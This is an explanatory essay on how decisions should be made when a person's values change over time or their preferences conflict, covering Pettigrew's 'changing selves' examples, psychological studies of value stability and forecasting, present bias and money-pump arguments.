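# Changing and inconsistent utility functions: which values should guide a decision?

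## What does it mean for a utility function to change or to be inconsistent?

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how much an agent values each of them. Economists and philosophers use such functions to work out which option a person has most reason to choose, and in the textbook case a single function applies for the person's whole life. But people rarely keep the same values for life. They change religion, fall ill or have children, and come to care about different things. They also hold preferences that conflict at the same time. Decision theorists, and philosophers who write about prudence (a person's concern for their own life as a whole), therefore ask whether a choice should serve the values the person has when choosing, the values they will have when living with the result, or some judgement about both.

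In *Delayed Gratification vs. a Time-Dependent Utility Function*, a student on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, describes being willing to lose 50 units of utility today to gain 1 unit on every later day, indefinitely. If the student's values stay the same, the trade breaks even after 50 days and yields a net gain from then on. But if those values change tomorrow, the daily gain might then seem neutral or even bad. The student was equally troubled by the opposite case, in which a trade that looks bad by today's values may look good by next year's, much as gold is a good buy for someone who expects its price to rise. The student was choosing between studying mathematics, a great love, and studying something less enjoyable that might do more good.

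We can total the trade in two ways, with different results. If we score every day by the student's values today, the gains continue at 1 a day whatever the student later thinks of them, and the trade is excellent. If we score each day by the values the student holds on that day, the total stays at −50 permanently, or at −20 if the values change after 30 days of gains.

The student also calls this utility function "internally inconsistent". People use that phrase for several different problems, which the standard theory helps distinguish.

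### Expected utility

Expected utility theory ranks options by a weighted average. For each option, take every state of the world that might obtain, multiply the utility of ending up there by the probability of that state given the option, and add the products:

V(option) = Σ P(state, given option) × U(option and state)

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) uses the example of a learner driver who must decide, four weeks before the test, whether to practise. To use invented numbers, the learner might rate passing after practice at 8, failing after practice at 1, passing without practice at 10 and failing without practice at 2. The chance of passing is 80% with practice and 40% without. Practising is then worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6, and not practising is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2. The learner should therefore practise, even though they rate passing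 without practice highest.

Where do such numbers come from? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic answer in the 1940s. They looked at preferences among lotteries, meaning gambles with known chances, and laid down four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
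- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the gamble is the same.

If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, then by the theorem there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. We can measure the agent's utilities by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. If the agent finds some outcome exactly as good as a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, that outcome has utility 0.7.

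This guarantee covers only one agent's preferences at one time. The four conditions don't constrain how an agent's preferences on one day relate to its preferences on another, so an agent could satisfy all four every day with a different utility function each day.

The choice of 0 and 1 was also arbitrary, and any other pair would have worked so long as the best outcome got the larger number. If we double all the learner's utilities and add 1, they become 17, 3, 21 and 5. Practising is then worth 14.2 and not practising 11.4, so the advice is the same. Temperature works the same way. 20°C looks like twice 10°C, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. So it means nothing to say that a person values one outcome four times as much as another. A change of scale does preserve the order of the outcomes and the relative sizes of the gaps between them, such as whether the step from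 one outcome to a second is twice as large as the step from a third to a fourth. The arbitrary scale is harmless when there is only one function, but it causes problems when someone compares a number from one function with a number from another.

### Three things people call an inconsistent utility function

Strictly speaking, a utility function cannot be inconsistent, because it assigns each outcome a single number, and numbers have a consistent order. If a person's preferences conflict badly enough, no utility function can represent them. A person who calls their utility function inconsistent may mean that their values change over time, that their preferences at one time conflict with each other, or that they predictably abandon their plans as the time to act approaches.

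Value change is a difference between what a person values at one time and at another. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) gives several examples. Some people move slowly from the political left to the right. Others change abruptly after a serious diagnosis. Some bring the change on themselves, such as a person with little time for family who decides to have a child, reasonably confident that their priorities will change when the child arrives. Each of these people may have a consistent utility function before the change and a different but also consistent one after it.

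It is easy to mistake other changes for changes in values. Someone who picks up an umbrella after hearing the forecast has changed a belief, but cares about staying dry exactly as much as before. Changes of taste are harder to classify. Pettigrew imagines someone who most enjoys lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays, and who must choose on Monday which flavour a friend should deliver on Friday. They should obviously choose chocolate. But arguably their values haven't changed, because they want the pleasure of eating all week and only the flavour that gives them the most pleasure changes. Similarly, a movement in exchange rates can change whether ten pounds or ten dollars buys more.

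Could every apparent change of values be like this? In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker gave this kind of explanation for addiction and the effects of advertising, which others had explained by changing tastes. The difficulty is finding something that stays constant. In the ice cream case, it can be pleasure. For someone who goes from wanting independence to wanting rules, the most natural candidate Pettigrew can find is "getting what one prefers", but then what the person prefers has changed. The proposal still gives a definite rule, which is to score each moment of a life by the preferences held at that moment. Pettigrew accepts this but objects that the rule gives too little weight to what the person values now. But this dispute is about how to choose, and both sides accept that something about the person has changed.

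Incoherent preferences are a different matter. These are preferences held at one time that no single utility function can represent, and the simplest example is a cycle. Suppose someone planning a holiday prefers the mountains to the coast, the coast to the city, and the city to the mountains. A utility function for this person would need

U(mountains) > U(coast) > U(city) > U(mountains)

and so would have to give the mountains a number larger than itself. (A clever trader could exploit the cycle with a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable and together leave the holidaymaker with a sure loss.)

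Gaps in a ranking are a milder failure. A person may have no view on whether a life in music would be better than a life in physics, which breaks the completeness condition. Some theorists represent such a person by a set of utility functions and attribute to the person only the rankings that all the functions share. This method can't represent a cycle, because no utility function ranks outcomes in a cycle, so the rankings they share can't contain one either.

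Time inconsistency is a predictable reversal of a plan as its date approaches, without new information. Offer someone 100 dollars in 30 days or 110 dollars in 31 days, and they may well decide to wait the extra day. Ask again on day 30, when the choice is 100 dollars now or 110 tomorrow, and the same person may grab the 100. A common model of this gives the utility of today, tomorrow, the day after and so on the weights

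1, βδ, βδ², βδ³, …

Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, a little below 1, which shrinks a benefit slightly for each day of delay. The other factor, β, is also below 1 and applies once to everything in the future. The extra weight this gives the present over all later times is called present bias.

If β = 0.8, δ = 0.999 and each dollar counts, for simplicity, as one unit of utility, the person plans to wait. Both sums are in the future today, so β shrinks them by the same proportion. The 100 dollars are worth 0.8 × 0.999³⁰ × 100, about 77.6, and the 110 dollars are worth 0.8 × 0.999³¹ × 110, about 85.3. On day 30, the 100 dollars are available immediately and get the full weight of 1, while the 110 dollars are worth only 0.8 × 0.999 × 110, about 87.9, so the person takes the 100. With β = 1 the preference could not reverse, because the ratio between the weights of consecutive days would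 always be the same. For these two sums, the plan reverses whenever δ is above 100/110 (about 0.909) and βδ is below it.

The person's taste for money did not change in this example. They applied the same rule on two dates and got different answers because "now" had moved. Their preferences also contained no cycle, since they had an orderly ranking on each date.

Real cases can combine these problems. In an example of temptation from Pettigrew, someone at 1 pm would most like to spend five minutes on social media, then none, then thirty. If they log on, by 1:05 they rank thirty minutes first and five minutes second. At 1:31 they return to their original ranking. Their values change only briefly, and they can foresee the change. Logging on for five minutes is therefore also a plan that predictably fails, and it leads to the outcome they ranked last at 1 pm.

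### What the numbers stand for

Does the holidaymaker with the cycle have any utilities at all? That depends on what a utility is, and decision theorists divide over it.

Constructivists take a utility function to be a summary of an agent's preferences, and theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's show when such a summary exists. If the preferences are circular, there is no such summary, and on this view it is meaningless to talk about the person's utilities. Realists think utilities measure the strength of a person's desires, and that preferences follow from those desires together with beliefs. A realist can say that the holidaymaker's desires for mountains, coast and city are real and have definite strengths, but that the preferences have failed to follow them.

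Pettigrew is a realist, mainly because he thinks realism fits how people deliberate. On his account, they form preferences by considering what is likely and what matters to them. Gambles are then only a way to measure how much a person wants something. People who take great risks for something usually want it very much, and Pettigrew borrows an example from the economist John Harsanyi, in which a person risks their life escaping a despotic government to get a university education. But a person can want something badly and still refuse to gamble for it, so this measure can be wrong, just as a thermometer can misread the temperature.

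Pettigrew concedes that if constructivism were true, the student's question would pose no puzzle. A person's present utilities would already cover everything they care about now, including how much consideration they wish to give to their past and future values. He credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with pressing him on this point. As a realist, however, he distinguishes between two kinds of utility. A local utility is what a person values at one particular time. A decision-making utility is the utility a person should use when choosing, and it may draw on local utilities from several times. The problem of changing values is how the decision-making utility should depend on the local ones. These definitions leave open the possibility that it should simply equal today's local utility.

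The distinction seems useful even for readers who are not drawn to realism. A constructivist can summarise the preferences of a person who has already decided how much weight to give their later values. The student had not decided this and was asking for help with it.

### Aneri's choice

Pettigrew's main test case is a woman called Aneri, who has two job offers, one to train as a police officer and one to work as a conservation officer for her local council. At present she values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation job would suit her fairly well, because it mostly involves following protocols written by committees but leaves some room for her own judgement. Police work leaves very little, and with her current values she would find it frustrating. But she knows that people tend to absorb the values of their workplace. If she joins the police, she will probably come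 to value conformity much more and stop finding the work frustrating. If she takes the conservation job, her values will stay as they are.

| Aneri's local utilities | Police work | Conservation work |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 | 5 |
| Later, if she joins the police | 10 | 1 |
| Later, if she takes the conservation job | 3 | 5 |

By her present values, she should take the conservation job, which she rates at 5, over the police job, which she rates at 3. If she should go by the values she will have while living the life she chooses, she should join the police, because she would then have a job she rates at 10 instead of one she rates at 5. (Pettigrew's verbal description of the case makes the later fit only very slightly better, a much smaller difference than his figures show.) Asking which choice she will approve of afterwards doesn't settle the matter, because she will approve of whichever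 one she makes. As a police officer she would rate police work at 10 and conservation at 1, and as a conservation officer she would rate conservation at 5 and police work at 3.

Her case involves only value change. Her preferences are never cyclic, and she gives no extra weight to the present. So she cannot resolve the difficulty by making her preferences consistent or by learning self-control.

Rescaling a utility function cannot reverse the comparison of 5 with 3, however, because both figures come from the same function, but it can reverse the comparison of 10 with 5, which come from different functions. If we multiply all the utilities of Aneri the police officer by 0.4, they still represent her values at that time equally well, but police work drops from 10 to 4, below the 5 for conservation. The argument for joining the police therefore needs all the figures to be on a common scale,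 and so would any weighted average of Aneri's present and later values. Pettigrew stipulates a common scale when he sets up the example. He recognises that he must defend it, because other philosophers have denied that one person's utilities at two different times can be compared at all.

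## How much do people's values change, and how inconsistent are they?

Aneri expects that police work would make her value conformity much more. Her dilemma would be rare if people's values hardly ever changed that much. Psychologists can check whether they do, because conformity and self-direction are both on Shalom Schwartz's standard list of ten basic values. The list also includes achievement, hedonism, and benevolence, which is care for the people close to one. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, where neighbouring values tend to go together and opposite ones conflict. Conformity, tradition and security make up a group called conservation. Self-direction and stimulation are on the opposite side and belong to a group called openness to change.

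### Stability of basic values

In *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, a 2025 study of people aged 18 to 75, the older people were, the less they valued hedonism. A comparison of different people at different ages can't be used to tell whether people lose interest in pleasure as they get older or whether today's older people never cared for it as much. That requires following the same people over time. In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch adults, who rated their values seven times between 2008 and 2020. Younger generations valued hedonism more than older ones did, but no generation's average rating of it changed in those 12 years. So the age difference, at least in the Netherlands, seems to come from generation rather than ageing.

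Average ratings of conformity and achievement didn't change either. The largest changes were among the Millennials, who were 21 on average at the start. They came to care more about benevolence, security, self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), and less about stimulation and power. Each older generation changed less. However, the sample included only 106 Millennials. The 1,599 were also the 24% of the original respondents who answered every time, and they were older and slightly better educated than the rest.

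An average can stay flat while individuals move in opposite directions, so researchers also calculate rank-order stability, the correlation between people's positions in the group at two dates. It is 1 if everyone keeps their place and 0 if earlier places don't predict later ones. Two other studies report comparable figures. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times over eight years (*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*). Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues analysed two German panels, one of 242 peace activists and sympathisers and one of 7,833 people from the general population (*Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, 2023).

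| Panel | Time between measurements | Rank-order stability |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch adults (Leijen and colleagues) | 1 year | 0.53 on average |
| The same adults | 12 years | 0.44 on average |
| Young adults (Vecchione and colleagues) | 4 years | 0.69, then 0.77, on average |
| German activists (Smallenbroek and colleagues) | about 3.5 years | 0.48 to 0.69 |
| German general population (Smallenbroek and colleagues) | 2 to 9 years | 0.32 to 0.72 |

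The two Dutch rows are the most informative, and they suggest that values change slowly. The correlation was 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after 12. Few people overhaul their values in a year, so most of the difference between 0.53 and a perfect 1 must come from something else, such as careless answers, passing moods or vague questions. If this noise is about equally strong every time, we can roughly correct for it by dividing 0.44 by 0.53. The result is about 0.83, which means that the correlation between people's underlying values fell by only about 17% as the interval grew from one year to 12.

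*Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, a paper from September 2026, reports experiments that asked people about their life values repeatedly within minutes. That was too short a time for the values themselves to change, so differences between a person's answers were noise. People gave more repeatable answers when they picked the best and worst items than when they ranked them. Some of the apparent change in any panel study therefore depends on how the researchers asked the question.

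Smallenbroek and colleagues take their figures as evidence that values keep developing through adulthood. In both German panels, between 40% and 55% of the variation in answers was within the same person over time. But steady trends explained only about 3% to 10% of the variation, and the rest could be real ups and downs, noise or both. The trends were also modest. Between the ages of about 28 and 46, the activists' average rating of conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a nine-point scale. Among people without higher education in the general population, it rose from 3.11 to 3.47 on a four-point scale between the ages of about 21 and 45. The questionnaire for the second panel measured conservation by asking how important it was to have a happy partnership and children, so some of the rise may simply mean that people in their forties have partners and children.

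Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ranked nine values in 2008 and in 2020. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.70, but a quarter of the sample scored 0.47 or lower, and at least one respondent's ranking almost reversed. A shift as large as Aneri's is therefore possible, though noise exaggerates these changes too. The psychologist Anat Bardi and colleagues measured the values of police trainees in England before training and nine months later. As Smallenbroek and colleagues summarise the study, trainees who already held certain values strongly were the most likely to develop them further. Aneri currently values conformity only a little more than self-direction, so this finding gives her forecast limited support.

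### Do people see the change coming?

Someone who wants to take their future values into account has to predict them first. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) argues that people of every age underestimate how much they will change. The researchers surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, who rated themselves as they were now and either as they had been ten years before or as they expected to be in ten years. They compared, for example, what 30-year-olds predicted for the next decade with what 40-year-olds remembered of the last one, so that both groups were describing the years between 30 and 40.

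The 30-year-olds predicted less change than the 40-year-olds remembered, and the pattern held across the age range. The regression coefficient for predicting change rather than remembering it was −0.14 for personality (7,519 people), −0.46 for basic values (2,717 people) and −0.19 for preferences such as a favourite food or best friend (7,130 people). The gap for values and preferences narrowed with age but remained among people over 50.

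In a final experiment with 170 people, one group said what they would pay today to see their current favourite band in ten years. Another group said what they would pay to see, within the next week, the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier. The first group offered 61% more. Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, points out that the second group knew things the first could not. They might have heard the band's later albums and disliked them, or already seen the band several times.

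Jarrett's main complaint is that Quoidbach and colleagues did not follow the same people over time. They compared predictions with memories, which may overstate how much people changed. They had anticipated this objection and used data from an American panel of 3,808 adults who had taken a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, actual stability in the panel was 0.52, remembered stability in their own sample was 0.51 and predicted stability was 0.65. The close match between actual and remembered stability is weaker evidence for the accuracy of the memories than it seems, because the panel took a different questionnaire and its 0.52 includes random error from two separate sittings. Without that error, actual stability would be higher and so closer to the predictions.

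The personality measure also misses change that people expect but whose direction they can't predict. Suppose a woman scores 5 for extraversion and thinks she is equally likely to be a 4 or a 6 in ten years. Her best single prediction is 5, so the researchers would record a predicted change of zero, although she is certain that she will change. Quoidbach and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed "as a person" and how much they would change, and found the same asymmetry. The questions about favourites also partly avoid it, since a person can answer "different" without naming the new favourite. But someone who gives each of five favourites a 60% chance of staying the same will sensibly answer "same" five times, even though she should expect two of them to change.

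Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, ran the kind of test Jarrett wanted, but on life satisfaction. They used three waves of the same American panel, with 2,390 adults. In the middle wave, people predicted how satisfied with life they would be in ten years, and nine years later they reported how satisfied they were. Most had been accurate or had expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, examined the same data and reached the opposite conclusion.

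Both can be right about the numbers, because people can predict too much change on average while each person predicts too little. For example, two people might rate their lives at 7 and expect an 8, but one ends up at 9 and the other at 5. Their average was expected to rise by 1 point and didn't rise at all, yet each of them moved by 2 points instead of 1. Harris and Busseri (2020), a reply to the criticism, is about average trends and individual differences. For a person making a decision, the individual error is the one that matters. Life satisfaction is not a value, though, so the result may not apply to values.

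Later work has found the asymmetry in new groups but has not settled how much of it is error. *Forever young* (2024) reports it in 256 children aged 4 to 11, but in another study the children did not show it when asked about other people. According to The Psychologist, Haas and Omura found it was stronger in American than in Japanese participants. Oleg Urminsky, Daniel Bartels and Sarah Molouki dispute the description. In an account by Chicago Booth, the business school where they did the work, Urminsky says that people do expect to change, mostly for the better.

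In the largest recent study, *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change in the population as a whole between the ages of 15 and 90. The respondents expected personality traits to change less than nearly everything else. The researchers estimated the actual changes from eight panels with 166,971 members, so they didn't have to rely on anyone's memory. They found that traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, health, income and self-esteem, and often more. But the misjudgement seemed to be confined to personality traits, so it would be rash to assume that people also misjudge how much their values change.

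### Projection bias

Economists have a more specific account of how such forecasts go wrong. George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2003 that people correctly foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate the distance. They called this projection bias. In its simplest form, a person's forecast of a future utility is a mixture of the true future utility and the present one:

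forecast = (1 − α) × future utility + α × present utility

If α is 0, the forecast is accurate, and if α is 1, the person expects to feel exactly as they do now. Aneri rates police work at 3 today and would rate it at 10 as a police officer, so with α = 0.5 she would forecast 6.5. With α = 0.8 she would forecast only 4.4, which is below the 5 she gives conservation work. She would turn down police work whenever α is above about 0.71, even if she had decided to rely entirely on her future values.

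In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007), Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang looked for the bias in orders of cold-weather clothing. A person who orders a coat on a bitterly cold day may overestimate how much they will want it later, and so be more likely to return it. They estimated a small effect: when the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F (about 17°C) lower, a return was 3.95 percent more likely.

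Such findings have other explanations. Cold weather might make customers mistakenly expect more cold weather, or it might just bring coats to mind. Buchheim and Kolaska list both alternatives in their study of advance tickets for an outdoor cinema, where only the weather on the night of the film should matter. *Daily Temperature and Sales of Energy-using Durables* found that people buy more air conditioners on hot days and search less carefully before they do, and suggests that memory and attention can explain this. Besides, wanting a coat when it is cold is much like wanting lemon sorbet on Mondays. A customer can always want the same thing, to be warm, and still misjudge how often a coat will provide it. The catalogue study is good evidence that people misjudge what they will want, but it doesn't show that they misjudge changes in what they fundamentally care about.

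### Cycles or noise?

The best-known evidence that people's preferences can be incoherent even on a single day comes from an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. He asked students to choose between pairs of gambles from a set of five. The first gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, the next an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75, and so on down to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Tversky drew the chances as slices of a wheel, which made neighbouring gambles hard to tell apart. A person might therefore take the larger prize in each neighbouring pair but prefer the better odds when comparing the first gamble with the last, so their preferences would form a cycle. Tversky picked eight students from a group of 18 because they had shown this tendency in a preliminary session. He had each of them choose from every pair 20 times, and found the pattern in several of them.

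People who face the same pair of gambles many times often don't choose the same one every time, so a single cycle may be an accident. Tversky therefore looked for cycles in each person's majority choices. By his standard, someone who picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, should also pick A over C at least half the time.

The psychologist Michel Regenwetter and his colleagues argued that this standard can find cycles in people who never have cyclic preferences. Suppose a person spends a third of the time ranking the gambles A, B, C, a third ranking them B, C, A, and a third ranking them C, A, B. Each ranking is perfectly orderly. Yet the person will choose A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. Regenwetter's group therefore asked whether any mixture of orderly rankings could have produced the choices.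 For three options, that requires

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

and the same for every other way of labelling the options. The person just described passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 is exactly 1. Someone who went round the same cycle 80% of the time would fail, because 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 is 1.4. When Regenwetter and his colleagues re-examined the classic data, including Tversky's, they concluded that mixtures of this kind could account for most of the apparent cycles.

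Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, made the same objection to a brain-imaging study that had scored its participants on an "index of intransitivity". They argued that the index wasn't based on a model of noisy choice, and they reclassified the participants by both of the standards above. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports a study with a larger set of repeated choices. Participants chose between artworks, between brands and between gambles, with 15 repetitions of each of ten pairs in each category. Most participants, including everyone with damage to the ventromedial frontal area, a part of the brain involved in valuing things, made choices that fitted a probabilistic model of transitivity.

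*Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) reviews this literature and calls violations of transitivity "relatively scarce", citing Regenwetter's work. *Transitivity, contextuality and decision making*, also from 2025, is more sceptical of the framework and doubts that people or animals consult anything like a utility scale when they decide. The two positions are compatible, since choices can fit an orderly ranking even if the chooser didn't use one.

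But the defence of transitivity creates a problem for anyone who wants a single utility function. The person with three rankings avoids having cyclic preferences only because their ranking keeps changing, which Regenwetter's model allows from one trial to the next. The apparent incoherence is then either something closer to value change over minutes or plain error, and we can't tell which from the choices alone.

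### What a consistency score measures

Economists have also measured coherence by checking whether any utility function could explain a person's choices. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) did this in the Netherlands in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, with a sample of 1,182 households according to the blog post *Who is rational?* (2011). In each of 25 rounds, participants divided tokens between a blue account and a red account, and a chance draw decided which account paid out. The computer drew a new budget line each round, so red tokens were sometimes more expensive than blue ones and sometimes cheaper.

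Suppose that in one round the participant could afford 100 blue tokens, 50 red or any mixture in between, and took 20 blue and 40 red. In another round the limits were 50 blue or 100 red, and the participant took 40 blue and 20 red. Each time, the other bundle would have used only 80% of the budget. The two choices therefore imply opposite preferences between the bundles, and no utility function that values more tokens over fewer can explain both.

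The usual score, which the economist Sydney Afriat devised, is 1 minus the share of each budget we would have to ignore to make such contradictions disappear. Here that share is 20%, so the participant scores 0.8. A perfectly consistent participant scores 1.

Unwise choices can still get a high score. Someone who put every token in the blue account in all 25 rounds would score 1, because a utility function that counts only blue tokens explains all their choices. If both accounts are equally likely to pay out, that is a poor strategy whenever red tokens are cheaper. People without conflicting desires can also get a low score if they misread the graph or lose interest by round 20.

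Choi and colleagues found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on consistency had 15% to 19% more household wealth. They treat consistency as a sign of good decision-making, which would help explain the difference in wealth, but the data are correlational. In the 2011 version of the paper, people with higher incomes and more education were more consistent, men were more consistent than women, and younger people were more consistent than older ones. In the Dutch panel on values, however, the youngest generation changed most. Young people may be the most consistent at any one time even though their values change the most over a decade, which is a good reason to treat inconsistency and change as separate problems.

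The kind of task matters too. In *Measurements of Rationality*, people who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers made more transitive choices when the options were abstract, but there was no clear difference when the options were concrete. A laboratory score may therefore be a poor guide to how someone would choose between two careers.

### Present bias for money and for effort

The evidence on time inconsistency comes mostly from experiments in which people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date and earn interest on whatever they leave until later. Economists call this design a convex time budget. A person with present bias allocates more to the earlier date when that date is today than when both dates are in the future.

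*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) collected 220 estimates of present bias from 28 articles that used the convex time budget method. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied a great deal, mainly depending on whether the reward was money or something else, such as being spared unpleasant work. Researchers seemed somewhat more likely to report results that showed present bias, and the difference between types of reward weakened after the correction for this selective reporting.

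In an experiment published in 2015, the economists Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger estimated the present-bias factor β at about 0.97 for money and 0.89 for dull computer tasks. This difference can change a decision. With a β of 0.97 and the daily discount of 0.999 used earlier, the person choosing between 100 dollars today and 110 tomorrow would wait, because the 110 dollars are worth about 106.6 today. Someone with a β of 0.89 might plan to do 100 tasks on Monday rather than 110 on Tuesday. But on Monday, Tuesday's 110 tasks feel like only 97.8, so the person puts them off.

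Money may produce less present bias than effort because people don't consume money when they receive it. A participant who gets 20 dollars today may spend it next month, and one who has to wait can spend other money in the meantime. Effort is harder to shift between dates. But Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela suggest in *How Soon is Now?* that the design of the experiments may also be partly responsible. Researchers often delay even the "immediate" payment a little so that early and late payments are equally convenient, and this delay would hide present bias if the bias applies only to what is available right now. Imai and colleagues also found that the length of this delay influenced estimates of present bias in studies with money.

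In many of these experiments, researchers also ask participants all the questions in one sitting. The answers show that people treat today differently from later dates, and researchers then use the model to predict that people will reverse their plans. To observe a reversal, they have to ask participants for a plan and check on the day whether they follow it. Even then, a participant may abandon the work because of new information, such as a child falling ill.

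### Reading a changed choice

Choi and colleagues observe in their working paper that economists have usually attributed differences between people's choices to preferences, constraints, information or beliefs. When one person chooses differently on two dates, the cause could be any of these, or simple error. The customer who returns the coat may care less about being warm than they did, which would be a change of values, but the company's records would look the same if they had found the coat too tight, moved to a milder town, or clicked on the wrong coat.

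Each design rules out some of these explanations. Asking the same question twice within minutes makes a real change of values unlikely, so it gives an estimate of error. The Dutch token experiment gave everyone the same task and rules in a single session, which removes most changes of circumstance, but it can't detect changes over years. Panels on values cover years, and respondents report their values directly, so researchers don't have to infer them from choices. But circumstances also change over those years. Leijen and colleagues point out that their 12 years included the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis and a rise in fear of terrorism. Their measure of security included an item on national security, which respondents may have rated higher because they thought national security was under threat, without caring about it any more than before.

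The scores in that panel also can't show whether a person's desires are stronger at one time than at another, which matters for Pettigrew's problem. To compare people who use rating scales differently, the researchers expressed each rating relative to the person's own average across all the values. The scores therefore measure how much someone cares about conformity compared with other things at that time. If Aneri joined the police and filled in the questionnaire ten years later, her scores could show that conformity had moved further ahead of self-direction, but not whether her 10 for police work then was a stronger desire than her 5 for conservation work now.

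## Can inconsistent preferences still guide a decision?

A holidaymaker who prefers mountains to coast, coast to city, and city to mountains can go a long time without noticing that these preferences run in a circle, because they know which they want when offered any two. A natural rule is to choose an option only if one prefers no other available option to it. When all three destinations are available, this rule excludes every one of them, because the holidaymaker always prefers another.

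Ordinary concerns can produce such a cycle. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 who could be a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. An extra $500 doesn't make up for dropping one rank, so the academic prefers full to associate and associate to assistant. But an extra $1,000 does make up for dropping two ranks, so they also prefer assistant to full.

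### The money pump

Suppose the holidaymaker has a ticket to the mountains and would pay a little over 1 unit of money to act on each of their preferences. A trader offers to swap the mountains for the city for a fee of 1. The holidaymaker prefers the city, so they accept. The trader then offers the coast in place of the city, and finally the mountains in place of the coast, for a fee of 1 each time. The holidaymaker accepts both offers. They now have their original ticket and are 3 units poorer, and the trader can start again. Gustafsson's academic loses $60 in the same way, by paying the dean $20 for each change of contract.

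Gustafsson thinks the holidaymaker couldn't prefer the city and still refuse to pay anything for it. If someone prefers one thing to another, they prefer it by some margin, so there should be some amount, perhaps tiny, that they would pay for it.

Few people ever meet such a trader, and most would stop after one lap. But the holidaymaker pays for something they could have kept for nothing, and they do so by following their own preferences. For this to reveal a fault in the preferences, they must know the whole series of offers from the start, since anyone can lose money to a trader who knows more than they do. Their preferences must also stay the same throughout. (People whose values change can run into sure losses too, but for a different reason.)

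### Seeing the trades coming

A holidaymaker who knows all the offers in advance can work backwards from the last one. Suppose the trader leaves for good at the first refusal. At the third offer, the holidaymaker would be holding the coast and would pay to get the mountains. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave them with the mountains and 3 units poorer, while refusing it would leave them with the city and 1 unit poorer. They prefer the city, so they would refuse. The first offer is then a choice between the mountains for nothing and the city for 1 unit, and they take the city. The pump fails because they pay only once, for something they prefer to what they had.

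In *Money Pump with Foresight*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed that a persistent trader can get round this. In Gustafsson's version, the trader makes three offers in total and repeats any that the holidaymaker refuses. Refusing the coast no longer secures the city, because the trader will offer the coast again and the holidaymaker will then take it. The holidaymaker foresees at the start that accepting every offer leads to the mountains, while refusing the first leads to the coast. They prefer the mountains, even with the fees, so they pay all three.

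This reasoning has a weak point. It requires the holidaymaker to predict what they would do after making an irrational choice, and to assume that they would go back to being rational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, find that assumption implausible and offer a pump that needs less. *Money-Pump Arguments* presents one of this kind, which we can adapt to the holiday. The trader announces three offers in advance, and the series ends as soon as the holidaymaker accepts one:

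1. Pay 1 unit and keep the mountains.
2. Swap the mountains for the coast, free of charge.
3. Swap the mountains for the city, free of charge.

At the third offer, the holidaymaker would take the city, which they prefer to the mountains. Knowing this, they would treat the second offer as a choice between the coast and the city, and take the coast. The first offer is then a choice between getting the coast and paying 1 unit for the mountains. They prefer the mountains by more than 1 unit, so they pay. Yet they could have kept the mountains without paying by refusing all three offers.

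Here the holidaymaker doesn't have to predict how they would behave after a mistake. Suppose a rational person could refuse the first two offers. They would take the city at the third, so they should have taken the coast at the second, and refusing it was irrational after all. The same reasoning rules out refusing the first offer. Gustafsson adds that if the person's preferences stay the same when an option improves by a penny, a trader can extend the series until the payment exceeds $1,000,000.

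### Refusing to trade

Most people would tell the trader to go away. At the third offer, though, the swap is free, no further offers will follow, and the holidaymaker prefers the city to the mountains. Refusing it would mean going against their own preference when they no longer have anything to fear from the trader.

A resolute person could do it by deciding at the outset to refuse everything and then sticking to the plan. Gustafsson rejects this solution because he assumes that a choice should depend only on the options a person can still reach, so an earlier plan is no reason to follow it now. A LessWrong post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, objects that real agents don't have to ignore their past choices. Someone who remembers giving up the mountains can decline to buy them back. The post says it is questioning the formal argument against cyclic preferences, not defending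 the preferences themselves.

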